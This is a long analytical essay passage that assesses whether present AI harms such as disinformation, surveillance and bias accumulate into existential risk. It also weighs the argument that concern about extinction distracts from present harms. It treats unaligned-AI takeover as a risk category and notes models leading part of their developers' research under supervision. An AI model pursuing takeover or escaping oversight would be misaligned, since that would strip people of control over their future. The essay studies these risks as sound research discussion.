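Ord's remarks on double catastrophes show why the accumulative hypothesis needs harms to reinforce one another. If two independent disasters each have a one in a hundred chance of happening, both will happen only one time in ten thousand. Many disasters are therefore unlikely to happen together unless some make others much more likely. Ord struggled to find numbers that made such combinations a large part of the total risk, but he thought few people had tried and said he was open to better attempts.

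A factor's contribution also depends heavily on which danger it makes worse. Ord puts the existential risk from natural pandemics at about one in 10,000 per century, so a factor that raised it by a tenth would add one in 100,000. He puts the risk from unaligned AI at one in ten, so raising it by a tenth would add one in 100, a thousand times as much. Anyone who accepts these numbers should worry about disinformation mostly because it could make governments worse at controlling advanced AI. But ethics researchers who regard an AI takeover as fantasy would calculate a much smaller contribution. Treating present harms as risk factors therefore brings back a disagreement that the accumulative hypothesis seemed to avoid.

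### A map from current AI to catastrophe

About a year and a half before Kasirzadeh posted her preprint, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) mapped how existing AI might make known existential risks worse. They presented it at the AI ethics conference AIES and hoped it would connect AI ethics and AI safety.

One side of the map shows the effects of current AI on social media, cybersecurity, and relations between states, corporations and citizens. The other side shows six ways humanity could lose its future: nuclear war, pandemics, environmental disaster, natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, unaligned general AI, and a repressive regime that nobody can remove. Arrows connect the two sides, some through general risk factors such as bad political decisions.

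On Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's map, disinformation can contribute to existential catastrophe by several routes. It damages political decision-making and makes both pandemics and climate change harder to control. Surveillance has one route, which leads to a permanent repressive regime. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen praise research on fairness, but bias has no route on their map because none of its seven kinds of arrow represents discrimination.

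They tentatively rank the effects by how many of the six risks each one influences. Rivalry between states ranks as especially important because it influences five, while surveillance seems "of less concern". They admit that this is speculative. It is also a poor method, since one strong connection could easily matter more than five weak ones. The map has no probabilities. It also deliberately leaves out most of AI's benefits, so it can't be used to judge whether AI as a whole makes humanity safer. It is most useful as a list of connections to investigate.

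### Disinformation

Disinformation is the harm that most clearly weakens a society's resilience. Some emergencies end well only if millions of people cooperate, which they are less likely to do if they misunderstand the danger or distrust whoever is giving the advice. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give the example of COVID-19, when false claims about vaccines spread on social media while governments were asking people to get vaccinated. They also describe a slower process in which polarised voters elect politicians who refuse to compromise, making it harder for parliaments to pass laws against serious dangers. Convincing deepfakes also let liars dismiss genuine recordings as fake.

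OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, is a good source on how propagandists use AI in practice. It describes a Russian campaign and an Iranian one whose ChatGPT accounts the company had closed.

The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They hired local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russia (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, though some activity seemed intended to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials publicly denied them. They also used it to report to their bosses (Huo,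 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*), and this exposed Russia's part in campaigns that nobody had previously traced to it.

The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that they produced nearly 100 articles, and Antoniuk reports that about a dozen outlets published them. The operators also posted AI-written comments on social media, which seem to have attracted little attention.

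The two campaigns differed in reach. The cheap comments had the least reach, although people often worry that AI will flood the internet with cheap propaganda. The Russian campaign, which drew the official denials, relied on a more traditional deception, and the local researchers apparently wrote much of what the centre published. Another Russian campaign, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), built an elaborate fake institute with its own index of national "sovereignty" and still seems to have reached only small audiences. OpenAI can only report the campaigns it catches, and the most successful ones may be among those it misses.

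A claim can also reach people without persuading them. An official denial shows that a claim reached a government, but voters may have ignored it. There is better evidence that AI can change people's minds when they are listening. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites a controlled debate experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was highly persuasive compared with human debaters. Together, the experiment and the campaigns suggest that propagandists' main difficulty is getting anyone to listen. This may become easier as people increasingly ask chatbots for advice.

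To show that disinformation changed an election, a researcher would need to compare voters who saw it with similar voters who did not, and find a difference larger than the winning margin, rather than just count articles. Even a changed result would not establish weaker resilience, because the resulting government could still handle an epidemic competently. Kasirzadeh's argument depends mainly on whether people who have seen years of disinformation cooperate less in an emergency, and by how much. This evidence makes disinformation a plausible risk factor but does not show even roughly how much it contributes.

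### Surveillance

Surveillance might lead to an existential catastrophe in two opposite ways. Kasirzadeh thinks it makes societies fragile. People who know that the state is watching them trust it less and speak less openly, so the society copes badly when a shock comes. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen worry that surveillance could make a government too stable, because citizens could never organise to remove it. Ord also counts this as an existential catastrophe. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he described "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime gains power over the whole planet and humanity can never escape. Nothing collapses in that world, so it does not fit the accumulative hypothesis as Kasirzadeh defines it.

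There is good evidence that governments of every kind watch their citizens. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite a 2019 study by Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which found that AI surveillance was spreading faster than experts had realised, in advanced democracies as well as closed autocracies. Kasirzadeh adds the more recent hacking of opposition politicians' phones in Greece and the Polish government's use of Pegasus spyware against civil society groups. These are serious abuses, but spyware can copy messages from a phone without using AI.

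For self-censorship, she relies on a 2024 paper by Daragh Murray and colleagues, which she says documents it "across multiple societies" and finds a direct correlation with AI surveillance. The paper's title refers more modestly to "insights from qualitative research" in Uganda and Zimbabwe. Such research can show in detail how the fear of surveillance changes what people say and whom they meet. It is much less suited to measuring how much self-censorship AI adds, especially in countries where critics had reasons to be careful long before the government bought any AI.

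Self-censorship can also make a regime seem impossible to remove when it isn't. In 1989 the economist Timur Kuran argued that revolutions take everyone by surprise because people who fear punishment hide what they think. A government can then look popular until its opponents learn from some small event how many of them there are. The East German secret police kept files on millions of people, and this surveillance made the government look more stable than it was. It fell later in 1989, within a few months of the first mass protests.

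AI might help governments learn what their citizens really think. Li and colleagues cite research showing that language models can infer private facts about people from ordinary text. A government that could do this reliably for political opinions would know who its opponents were before they knew about each other. Such surveillance might keep a regime in power for much longer than informers and paper files could.

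But a long-lived dictatorship is far from a permanent one. To count as an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, the regime would also have to control the whole world, or at least face no rival that could outlast it. Evidence that surveillance helps a government survive another ten years would support only the first part of this route.

It is unclear whether surveillance raises existential risk overall. The same monitoring that frightens a journalist might also catch a group trying to make a deadly pathogen. Eliminating all AI surveillance would make people freer, but it could raise or lower the total risk.

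### Bias and the wrongful arrest

Bias is the hardest of the three harms to connect to human survival. In Kasirzadeh's MISTER scenario, it appears only as discriminatory profiling, listed under rights infringement, and is not a separate step in the final collapse. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), classes biased hiring and lending as individual or local harms, but includes mass surveillance and the breakdown of democracy under AI disinformation among possible global catastrophes.

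Suppose a shop's camera films a thief, and the police run the picture through a face-recognition program. The program returns the photograph of a man who was at work across town during the theft. Detectives treat the match as proof, arrest him in front of his children and hold him for two nights. He loses his job, and a prosecutor eventually drops the case.

Several more things would have to happen for this arrest to affect humanity's future. Similar mistakes would have to be common and fall mainly on one group. The uneven error rates that Buolamwini and Gebru found are some reason to expect this, although they tested programs that guess a person's gender, not ones that identify suspects. Members of that group would then have to hear about the arrests and trust the police less, which is plausible.

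Next, their distrust would have to spread to the institutions that deal with emergencies. This is less obvious, because somebody who is afraid of the police may still trust her doctor. Then there would have to be an emergency in which public cooperation made a large difference. A pandemic would qualify, but a cyberattack on a power grid mostly would not, since engineers do the repairs. Finally, humanity would have to be so close to existential catastrophe that this loss of cooperation determined whether it ever recovered.

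Suppose, very generously, that each of the five steps before the last has an even chance, given the ones before it. These steps are common and uneven mistakes, distrust of the police, wider distrust, a suitable emergency, and enough refusals to make that emergency much worse. The chance of all five happening would be only about 3%, and the final step is surely far less likely than any of them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue more generally in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that every link in such a chain needs its own argument, and that evidence for one does not automatically support the rest. Evidence of racial bias in face recognition, however strong, bears mainly on the beginning of this chain.

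The contribution looks even smaller if we imagine pressing Ord's button, which would remove the errors of face-recognition programs but leave the rest of policing as it was. Officers also arrest innocent people because witnesses make mistakes, and many minorities distrusted the police long before the software existed. Even if that distrust is a risk factor, the programs cause only part of it.

Bias can also weaken resilience more directly. Banks all adopting the same faulty model is one example, though the danger there comes from every bank making the same mistake at once, and a fault that hurt all applicants equally could be just as destabilising. Medicine offers a better example. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found racial bias in an algorithm that American health systems used to manage patients' care. If a similar algorithm decided who got treatment during an epidemic, the disease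 might persist among the people it overlooked and spread from them to everyone else. The unfairness itself would then make the emergency worse, and epidemiologists could estimate by how much.

A worse epidemic would still be far from an existential catastrophe. Most biased systems, including the one that led to the arrest, probably contribute negligibly to existential risk, though the man's complaint against the police doesn't depend on whether they do.

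### What social media can show

Social media is the closest thing to a precedent, because billions of people have used it for years and its effects come from many small encounters. Li and colleagues, computer scientists at Arizona State University, look to it for lessons about chatbots. They define accumulative risk more narrowly than Kasirzadeh does, as risk that develops through repeated use, the order of events, and feedback between a person and an AI system. They believe safety tests miss this risk, because a tester who checks each answer separately may approve every one while a user's judgement slowly gets worse.

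Some evidence suggests that the effects of small encounters can add up. One study found that people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage online were more likely to express it again. Users with similar views also tend to cluster together, so a person may get a very narrow picture of the world even if each post they see is acceptable on its own. In a 2026 experiment, three weeks of using a sycophantic chatbot, one that keeps agreeing with its user, made people less satisfied with their dealings with others.

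Other results are less worrying. Among adolescents, social media use was associated with better moods for some, worse moods for others, and little or no difference for the rest. A four-week randomised trial of chatbots found no significant effect from the type of chatbot or conversation assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more did fare worse, but they may have used it more because they were already unhappy. Li and colleagues also cite studies in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness.

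They caution that social media suggests mechanisms to investigate in AI but does not prove that repeated AI use is harmful. The precedent supports the idea that effects can build up unnoticed, which Kasirzadeh's argument depends on. But the studies measured individuals' moods, opinions and habits. To learn about systemic resilience, researchers would have to find out whether heavy exposure makes a town or a country worse at coping with, say, a flood. Social media has also grown alongside attempts to limit its harms, so its history partly reflects those attempts.

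### Resistance and repair

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that Kasirzadeh leaves out this pushing back. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he criticises her scenario and a similar one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in which people gradually lose influence over an economy and a state that AI increasingly runs. He complains that both scenarios contain only positive feedback, which makes a disturbance grow, and no negative feedback, which counteracts it, so society slides towards disaster while its members look on.

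Jedlička argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Countries also differ. The European Union's labour protections may soften the shock of automation, and the Chinese government can intervene directly in how companies deploy AI. He therefore expects many branching futures and doubts that the whole world would decline together.

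The evidence on the three harms includes many examples of correction. OpenAI closed the propagandists' accounts, and officials denied the propagandists' stories. In Poland, the party that governed while the authorities used Pegasus lost its majority in 2023, and the new parliament opened an inquiry. A wrongful arrest can lead to a lawsuit and then to stricter rules for the police. Researchers who count only the harms will overestimate how much resilience a society has lost.

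Jedlička overstates his case against Kasirzadeh. Her zigzag graph allows for partial recoveries, and in a footnote she asks how to tell when negative feedback "can no longer contain an escalating process". Her surveillance example includes citizens who resist, though this only provokes more surveillance. A fairer criticism is that she allows for repair but never explains why it would eventually fail.

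Resisting AI's harms does not necessarily repair them. One of Jedlička's examples is the printing press, which helped to spread the Reformation and plausibly contributed to the Thirty Years' War. He imagines AI dividing societies into "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals", whose conflict could turn violent. That would not reassure someone worried about collapse, and riots are part of the disaster in the MISTER scenario. Jedlička also warns that past societies' success at correcting themselves does not guarantee ours, partly because the societies that failed did not survive to report it. His critique makes a smooth decline less plausible, but it gives little reason to think that a rougher path would be safer.

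He does identify one kind of correction that applies to Kasirzadeh's work. He uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval that begins before advanced AI arrives, because people expect it, and that changes how the technology develops. A prediction can defeat itself in this way. If governments believed Kasirzadeh and repaired the damage in time, they would prevent the collapse she describes.

### From disruption to permanent collapse

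Kasirzadeh wrote before Jedlička, but two of her replies to other objections are relevant to his. She argues that the world is now too interconnected for failures to stay local, and that the complexity of her model is a reason to build better monitoring.

Interconnection is a real source of danger, but it also makes it easier to get help. A country that has lost its harvest can import food, and a laboratory that develops a vaccine can share it with the world. Kasirzadeh would need to show that the added exposure to distant failures outweighs the added access to help.

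The damage from bias, disinformation and surveillance would also have to be permanent to count as existential. Grey and Segerie class a disaster that affects about a tenth of the world's population as catastrophic, not existential, if humanity eventually recovers. They cite earlier work that found an irrecoverable collapse possible but extremely improbable. Ord is also fairly optimistic about recovery. Discussing extreme global warming with 80,000 Hours, he argued that nobody would rule out a civilisation arising on a distant planet just because it had only a third of the Earth's land. He therefore doubts that losing much of our own habitable land would make civilisation impossible here.

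Sienicki and Sienicki add that people live in very different circumstances around the world, so some groups may adapt even after a severe disaster. They also point out that recovery need not mean rebuilding today's institutions, since a different civilisation could still give humanity a viable future. These considerations do not rule out a permanent collapse, especially if the same disaster ruined the environment, but they make it the least supported part of the accumulative hypothesis.

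Kasirzadeh acknowledges that the simulations and thresholds are still missing. She adds that researchers would have to check any model against historical data and controlled experiments, and quantify the combined risk.

A toy calculation shows how much the outcome would depend on those numbers. Suppose a society has 100 units of resilience, AI's harms destroy five units a year, and courts, journalists, engineers and voters restore four. After fifty years the society has lost half its resilience, and a shock it would once have survived might destroy it. If they restore five units a year, it has lost nothing. A researcher who underestimated annual repair by one unit would therefore mistake a stable society for a declining one. Kasirzadeh has not yet proposed a unit for measuring resilience.

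## Whether concern about extinction takes attention from present harms

Many researchers in AI ethics argue that talk of extinction draws attention and resources away from the harms AI is already causing. If this distraction argument is right, reconciling the AI ethics and AI safety communities, as Kasirzadeh hopes to do, would require resolving a conflict over resources as well as one over ideas.

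People with very different aims use the argument. Gebru has used it against technology companies, and Nick Clegg used a version of it while he was Meta's president of global affairs. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments from debates about AI risk, groups together four speakers who object to fear of doom. Their reasons include that this fear leads to restrictions that hold back progress and that it takes attention from more concrete harms.

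### The argument in premises

The argument has appeared mostly in interviews, blog posts and opinion pieces. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, put it into a form that philosophers can test:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - (a) It increases hype and investment.
   - (b) Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
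   - (c) AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
   - (d) Political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on AI that does not exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from dealing with those harms.

For each effect, the paper examines whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take anything away from efforts to address present harms. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the authors are not entirely neutral.

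Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, reaching $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction caused this. They think ChatGPT explains it better, since its success attracted investors and the faster development then alarmed people. But OpenAI made ChatGPT, and its founders had started the organisation in 2015 partly because they worried about dangerous AI, so in at least one case such worry led to more AI development. Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that a decade of such worry has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, and that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" whenever somebody predicts the end of humanity. He gives no figures to separate investors attracted by fear from those attracted by a popular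 product.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that academics, politicians and campaigners take part in the debate as well as executives, and that tobacco and energy executives dominated discussions of their own industries without any help from existential risk. Those executives usually played down the dangers, however, whereas Gebru thinks AI companies profit from playing them up. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses their leaders of marketing unreliable systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves, so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. The tobacco comparison explains why executives get a hearing, but it doesn't answer her complaint about how AI executives use it.

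Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. In February 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. A few months later, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted everyone to talk about catastrophe would be unlikely to do that. Both examples are reasonable evidence against a coordinated strategy, though we can learn little from them about what companies say to lawmakers in private.

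Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. These are good counterexamples to the claim that politicians care only about future risks, though they involve only two politicians.

Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention and resources given to one cause are not always taken from another. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing bias and toxic language from training data might be a priority for someone worried about present harms but do little to prevent extinction. They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported".

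This seems fair to the argument as stated, but it lumps together several kinds of competition. Newspaper readers can worry about extinction and present harms at once, so evidence that they are not distracted does not show how concern about extinction affects budgets, researchers' time or laws. A foundation, for example, cannot spend the same dollar on both.

### Public attention

The best evidence is about readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

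Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each study into four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate dangers such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The headlines were real, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

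Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Across the studies, Hoes and Gilardi asked them how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table gives the average change among people who had read the existential headlines. The p-values account for the many hypotheses tested, and a value below 0.05 usually means a difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

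| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
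| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk. Most ratings of immediate harms also rose slightly, whereas distraction should have lowered them. The exception was in the May study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a drop that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The drop did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each person rated every statement instead of one from each category. However, the June study had no British participants, so it could not rule out an effect in Britain.

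People in all groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally. This is strange if they were thinking of human extinction, and it suggests that the impact scale was not very informative.

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a good reason to doubt that a few articles about extinction make readers care less about bias. But their participants answered straight after a single reading, and nobody knows what years of such articles would do. Participants could also rate both dangers highly, while a legislature with limited time has to choose between them. And because the experiment supplied the headlines, it could not detect whether a newspaper had dropped a story about a biased welfare system to make room for one about extinction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than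 Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI as human, also treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as open questions.

Swoboda and colleagues draw on rougher, non-experimental evidence from a late-2023 review by Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance. That spring, the release of GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's resignation had made extinction a major news story. Grunewald found that Google searches for AI ethics organisations and several of their best-known advocates held steady or rose during and after this period. Whittaker, Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gained Twitter followers unusually fast.

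Interest in AI as a whole was also rising, which could have hidden a distraction effect. Grunewald tried to allow for this with a statistical model. In the model, more interest in extinction was associated with more searches for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League and fewer for copyright, but most of the estimated effects were indistinguishable from zero. He admitted that the model left out other likely causes and that the evidence, which is now three years old, was weak.

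The subject returned to the news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over what he called the industry's recklessness about humanity's future. Less than a week later, two more researchers from leading laboratories warned of extinction (Wright, 2026, *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns*). In November, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, complained that the focus on existential risk was "stealing all the attention". He said he would like more discussion of how policy could encourage companies to use AI to assist workers instead of replacing them (Mills, 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*). His claim is about which subjects get discussed at all. To test it, somebody would have to count what news organisations published before and after September, and compare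 it with what they would probably have published anyway.

### Money and researchers

Money is easier to count, but it is hard to say where it would otherwise have gone. Marcus estimates that people worried about extinction have raised close to a billion dollars, perhaps more. If those donors would otherwise have paid for work on present harms, such as audits of police software, that work has lost a lot of funding. But many of them are effective altruists, who might have given the money to global health, so spending on AI safety could mainly be taking money from causes like malaria prevention. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the related point that doubts about existential risk from AI would strengthen the case for work on poverty, global health and climate change, as well as on AI's immediate harms.

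Grunewald looked at grants to AI ethics groups and found no sign that concern about extinction had reduced their funding. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. It also increased its annual support for Gebru's research institute. But foundations take months to decide on a grant, so these grants may reflect priorities set before extinction became news. A group's funding can also grow by less than it would have if work on extinction had not competed for the money.

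Direct competition is more likely inside a company, where one executive may set the budgets for both kinds of work. The cuts to trust and safety teams that Lazar and Nelson pointed out fit the distraction argument, but companies might have made them anyway to save money.

Researchers' time is limited as well. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares papers from universities and AI companies and finds that, judged by citations, research on ethics and bias is far more prominent in the universities' work. It also finds that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, which they can adjust before release, and less as a statistical problem that appears when people use the model. An engineer could make a chatbot polite about every ethnic group without learning whether a bank that uses it turns down Black applicants more often.

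This is a loss for anyone who wants to know how AI affects people, but fear of extinction may not be the cause. Companies have an obvious reason to study what they can fix before a product goes on sale. Blaming fear of extinction would require knowing what safety researchers would do without it. Some might study present harms such as discrimination, while others might do unrelated work such as advertising.

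### Legislative time

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues gave perhaps the clearest account of how concern about extinction could take attention from present harms. They pointed out that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many dangers, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. They supported some research on existential risk but opposed making it a "global priority", because calling something a priority means putting it ahead of something else. They compared the risk with that of an asteroid strike, which could also destroy humanity but receives relatively little money because it is so improbable.

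The number of AI laws can grow. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) notes that American states had one AI law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. Legislatures can give more time to a subject that alarms people, perhaps by giving less to roads or schools. Grunewald found that members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy in the second half of 2023, while news coverage of extinction was still recent.

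Migineishvili and colleagues also read all 18 reports that state AI committees had published. The committees gave more weight to AI's benefits than to its risks, which they often treated superficially. Hopes for AI's benefits can therefore draw a legislature's attention away from present harms, whether or not its members fear extinction.

The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 gives the critics better evidence. Grunewald reported that three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers replied that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable, since climate summits also concentrate on global warming and leave air pollution to others. The comparison works only if someone else is actually dealing with bias and misinformation.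 *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a House of Lords warning that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

Richards and colleagues make a stronger point, which is that a law meant to prevent extinction could make present harms harder to deal with, even if legislators had unlimited time. Suppose a government stops companies from publishing their most capable models, so that nobody can lose control of a copy. The same rule could prevent independent researchers from examining the models for bias, and protect the largest companies from competitors.

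### Whether the danger is only speculative

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues that if existential risk is fantasy, even a small diversion of resources to it is a waste. El Louadi divides AI's risks into observable ones, such as lost jobs, bias and the concentration of computing power, and speculative ones, such as a misaligned superintelligence. He says that confusing the two has diverted funding and political attention, helped dominant companies escape regulation, and led the public to accept present harms as the price of avoiding an apocalypse. He calls these consequences "observable" but gives no figures for any of them. His one example of misallocation is the industry's rising research spending, most of which pays for building AI rather than preventing extinction.

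His argument that the danger is speculative relies on evidence up to November 2025. He says that by then AI had shown no sustained self-improvement, progress had followed a smooth curve with no sign of acceleration, and revenues lagged far behind investment.

One of his graphs could not have shown an acceleration even if there had been one. It plots loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. He presents its smooth line as the observed record, but he calculated it from the growth in computing power, using an established formula for how loss falls as computing power increases, so the line could not show any departure from that formula. He also points to shrinking annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but scores on any test must level off as they approach 100%.

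El Louadi had also allowed that progress might accelerate later, and within a year it did. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, so it falls short of the independent self-improvement El Louadi was looking for, but it is no longer true that models contribute little to their own development. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July, by Benjamin Todd's count in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

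None of this makes extinction likely, but it makes the subject much harder to dismiss as science fiction. El Louadi's concern about the concentration of power still applies, and faster progress probably makes it more urgent.

A real danger can also take resources from other problems. During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals postponed cancer screening, and some patients learned too late that they were ill. Many of those decisions were probably right, but they still harmed those patients. Critics can therefore be wrong about the risk of extinction and still be right that concern about it takes resources from work on present harms. Grunewald eventually decided that the debate about distraction was itself a distraction, because whether that trade-off is justified depends on how large each risk is.

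### What competition would mean for reconciliation

If the two concerns do not compete, there is less conflict for Kasirzadeh's argument to remove. Some of the resentment would rest on a mistake, which evidence could correct without any theory of how societies collapse. Narayanan's change of mind is an example. In May 2023, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks of a technology come from the people who control it. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared in 2025, Narayanan publicly admitted that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, and said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the two coalitions had often benefited from each other in policy since Biden's executive order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

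If work on extinction risk and work on present harms do compete for money, agreeing on how the two problems are causally connected will not create more of it. Suppose a foundation has $10 million to spend on AI and must choose between auditing welfare algorithms and research on controlling advanced systems. If Kasirzadeh convinces its director that biased algorithms weaken systemic resilience, the foundation still has only $10 million. A donor who funds only work on existential risk might begin to consider the audits, but any money for them would come from another safety project.

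The auditors might even do worse than before. They used to ask for money because the algorithms were treating people unjustly. If the director now ranks every project by how much it reduces existential risk, they will have to show that a fairer welfare system reduces that risk more than research on controlling advanced AI does, and they will probably fail.

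## The objection that the hypothesis dilutes existential risk

Safety researchers have their own reason to be wary of Kasirzadeh's proposal, because it could dilute the concept of existential risk. If bias audits and fact-checking count as work on existential risk, the term may no longer identify the few dangers that could end humanity's future, and funding may shift away from those dangers. The objection also includes a suspicion about how companies and governments would use a broader label.

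Hardly anyone has published this objection. Häggström expected AI ethics and AI safety researchers to accuse each other equally of stealing attention, but from the safety side he found little beyond an occasional snide remark and Hinton's ranking of AI takeover above bias. The safety researchers he talks to almost never object to the work that ethics researchers do, only to being told to stop talking about extinction. Häggström is on the safety side himself, so he may be judging it too favourably, and he was writing in June 2024. But no critic seems to have pressed the objection against Kasirzadeh in print since then. A reader has to assemble it from older definitions, forum posts about related ideas, and ordinary reasoning about budgets.

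### Whether a catastrophe has to be sudden

The best support for the complaint that the hypothesis changes the meaning of "existential risk" is Ord's description of a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". In the passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, he adds that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history" and "the point where we failed". On this view, decades of disinformation, surveillance and unemployment are not an existential catastrophe.

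The exclusion makes sense in some cases. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year, so over a century they would kill more people than the Second World War did. They would still not be an existential catastrophe, because humanity could go on flourishing. These deaths only add up, whereas the disruptions in the accumulative hypothesis combine to bring about something further. It is far from clear that Ord meant to exclude disruptions that combine in this way.

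Elsewhere Ord allows for slow catastrophes. Michael Aird collected the evidence in a 2020 forum post for Convergence Analysis, a research organisation. Aird shares the fear of dilution, warning against "concept creep" and complaining that people use "existential risk" for disasters that would leave most of humanity's potential intact. But he also points out that Ord counts climate change as a possible existential catastrophe even though the worst of it might come long after this century, because only the point of no return has to fall within the century. Ord would also count an irrevocable decision to give up technological progress, which may do permanent damage even if nobody suffers at the time. He compares it to parents deciding not to educate their child.

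In *The precipice* (2020), Ord sorts existential catastrophes by what humanity gets locked into: a world without people, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation with little or no value. The classification does not depend on speed, and Kasirzadeh's collapse would fit easily into the second group. When Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, his list of dangers already included the gradual erosion of humanity's potential or core values. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues whose scenario Jedlička criticised, quotes Bostrom's reason for caring about such a slow "whimper", which is that choices in the near future might determine whether it happens.

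More exact definitions don't require suddenness either. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys several, most of which turn on how much of the future's value humanity loses. One compares humanity's prospects at two times, t₁ and t₂. An existential catastrophe occurs between them if

E(t₁) − E(t₂) > α × [E(t₁) − E(extinction)]

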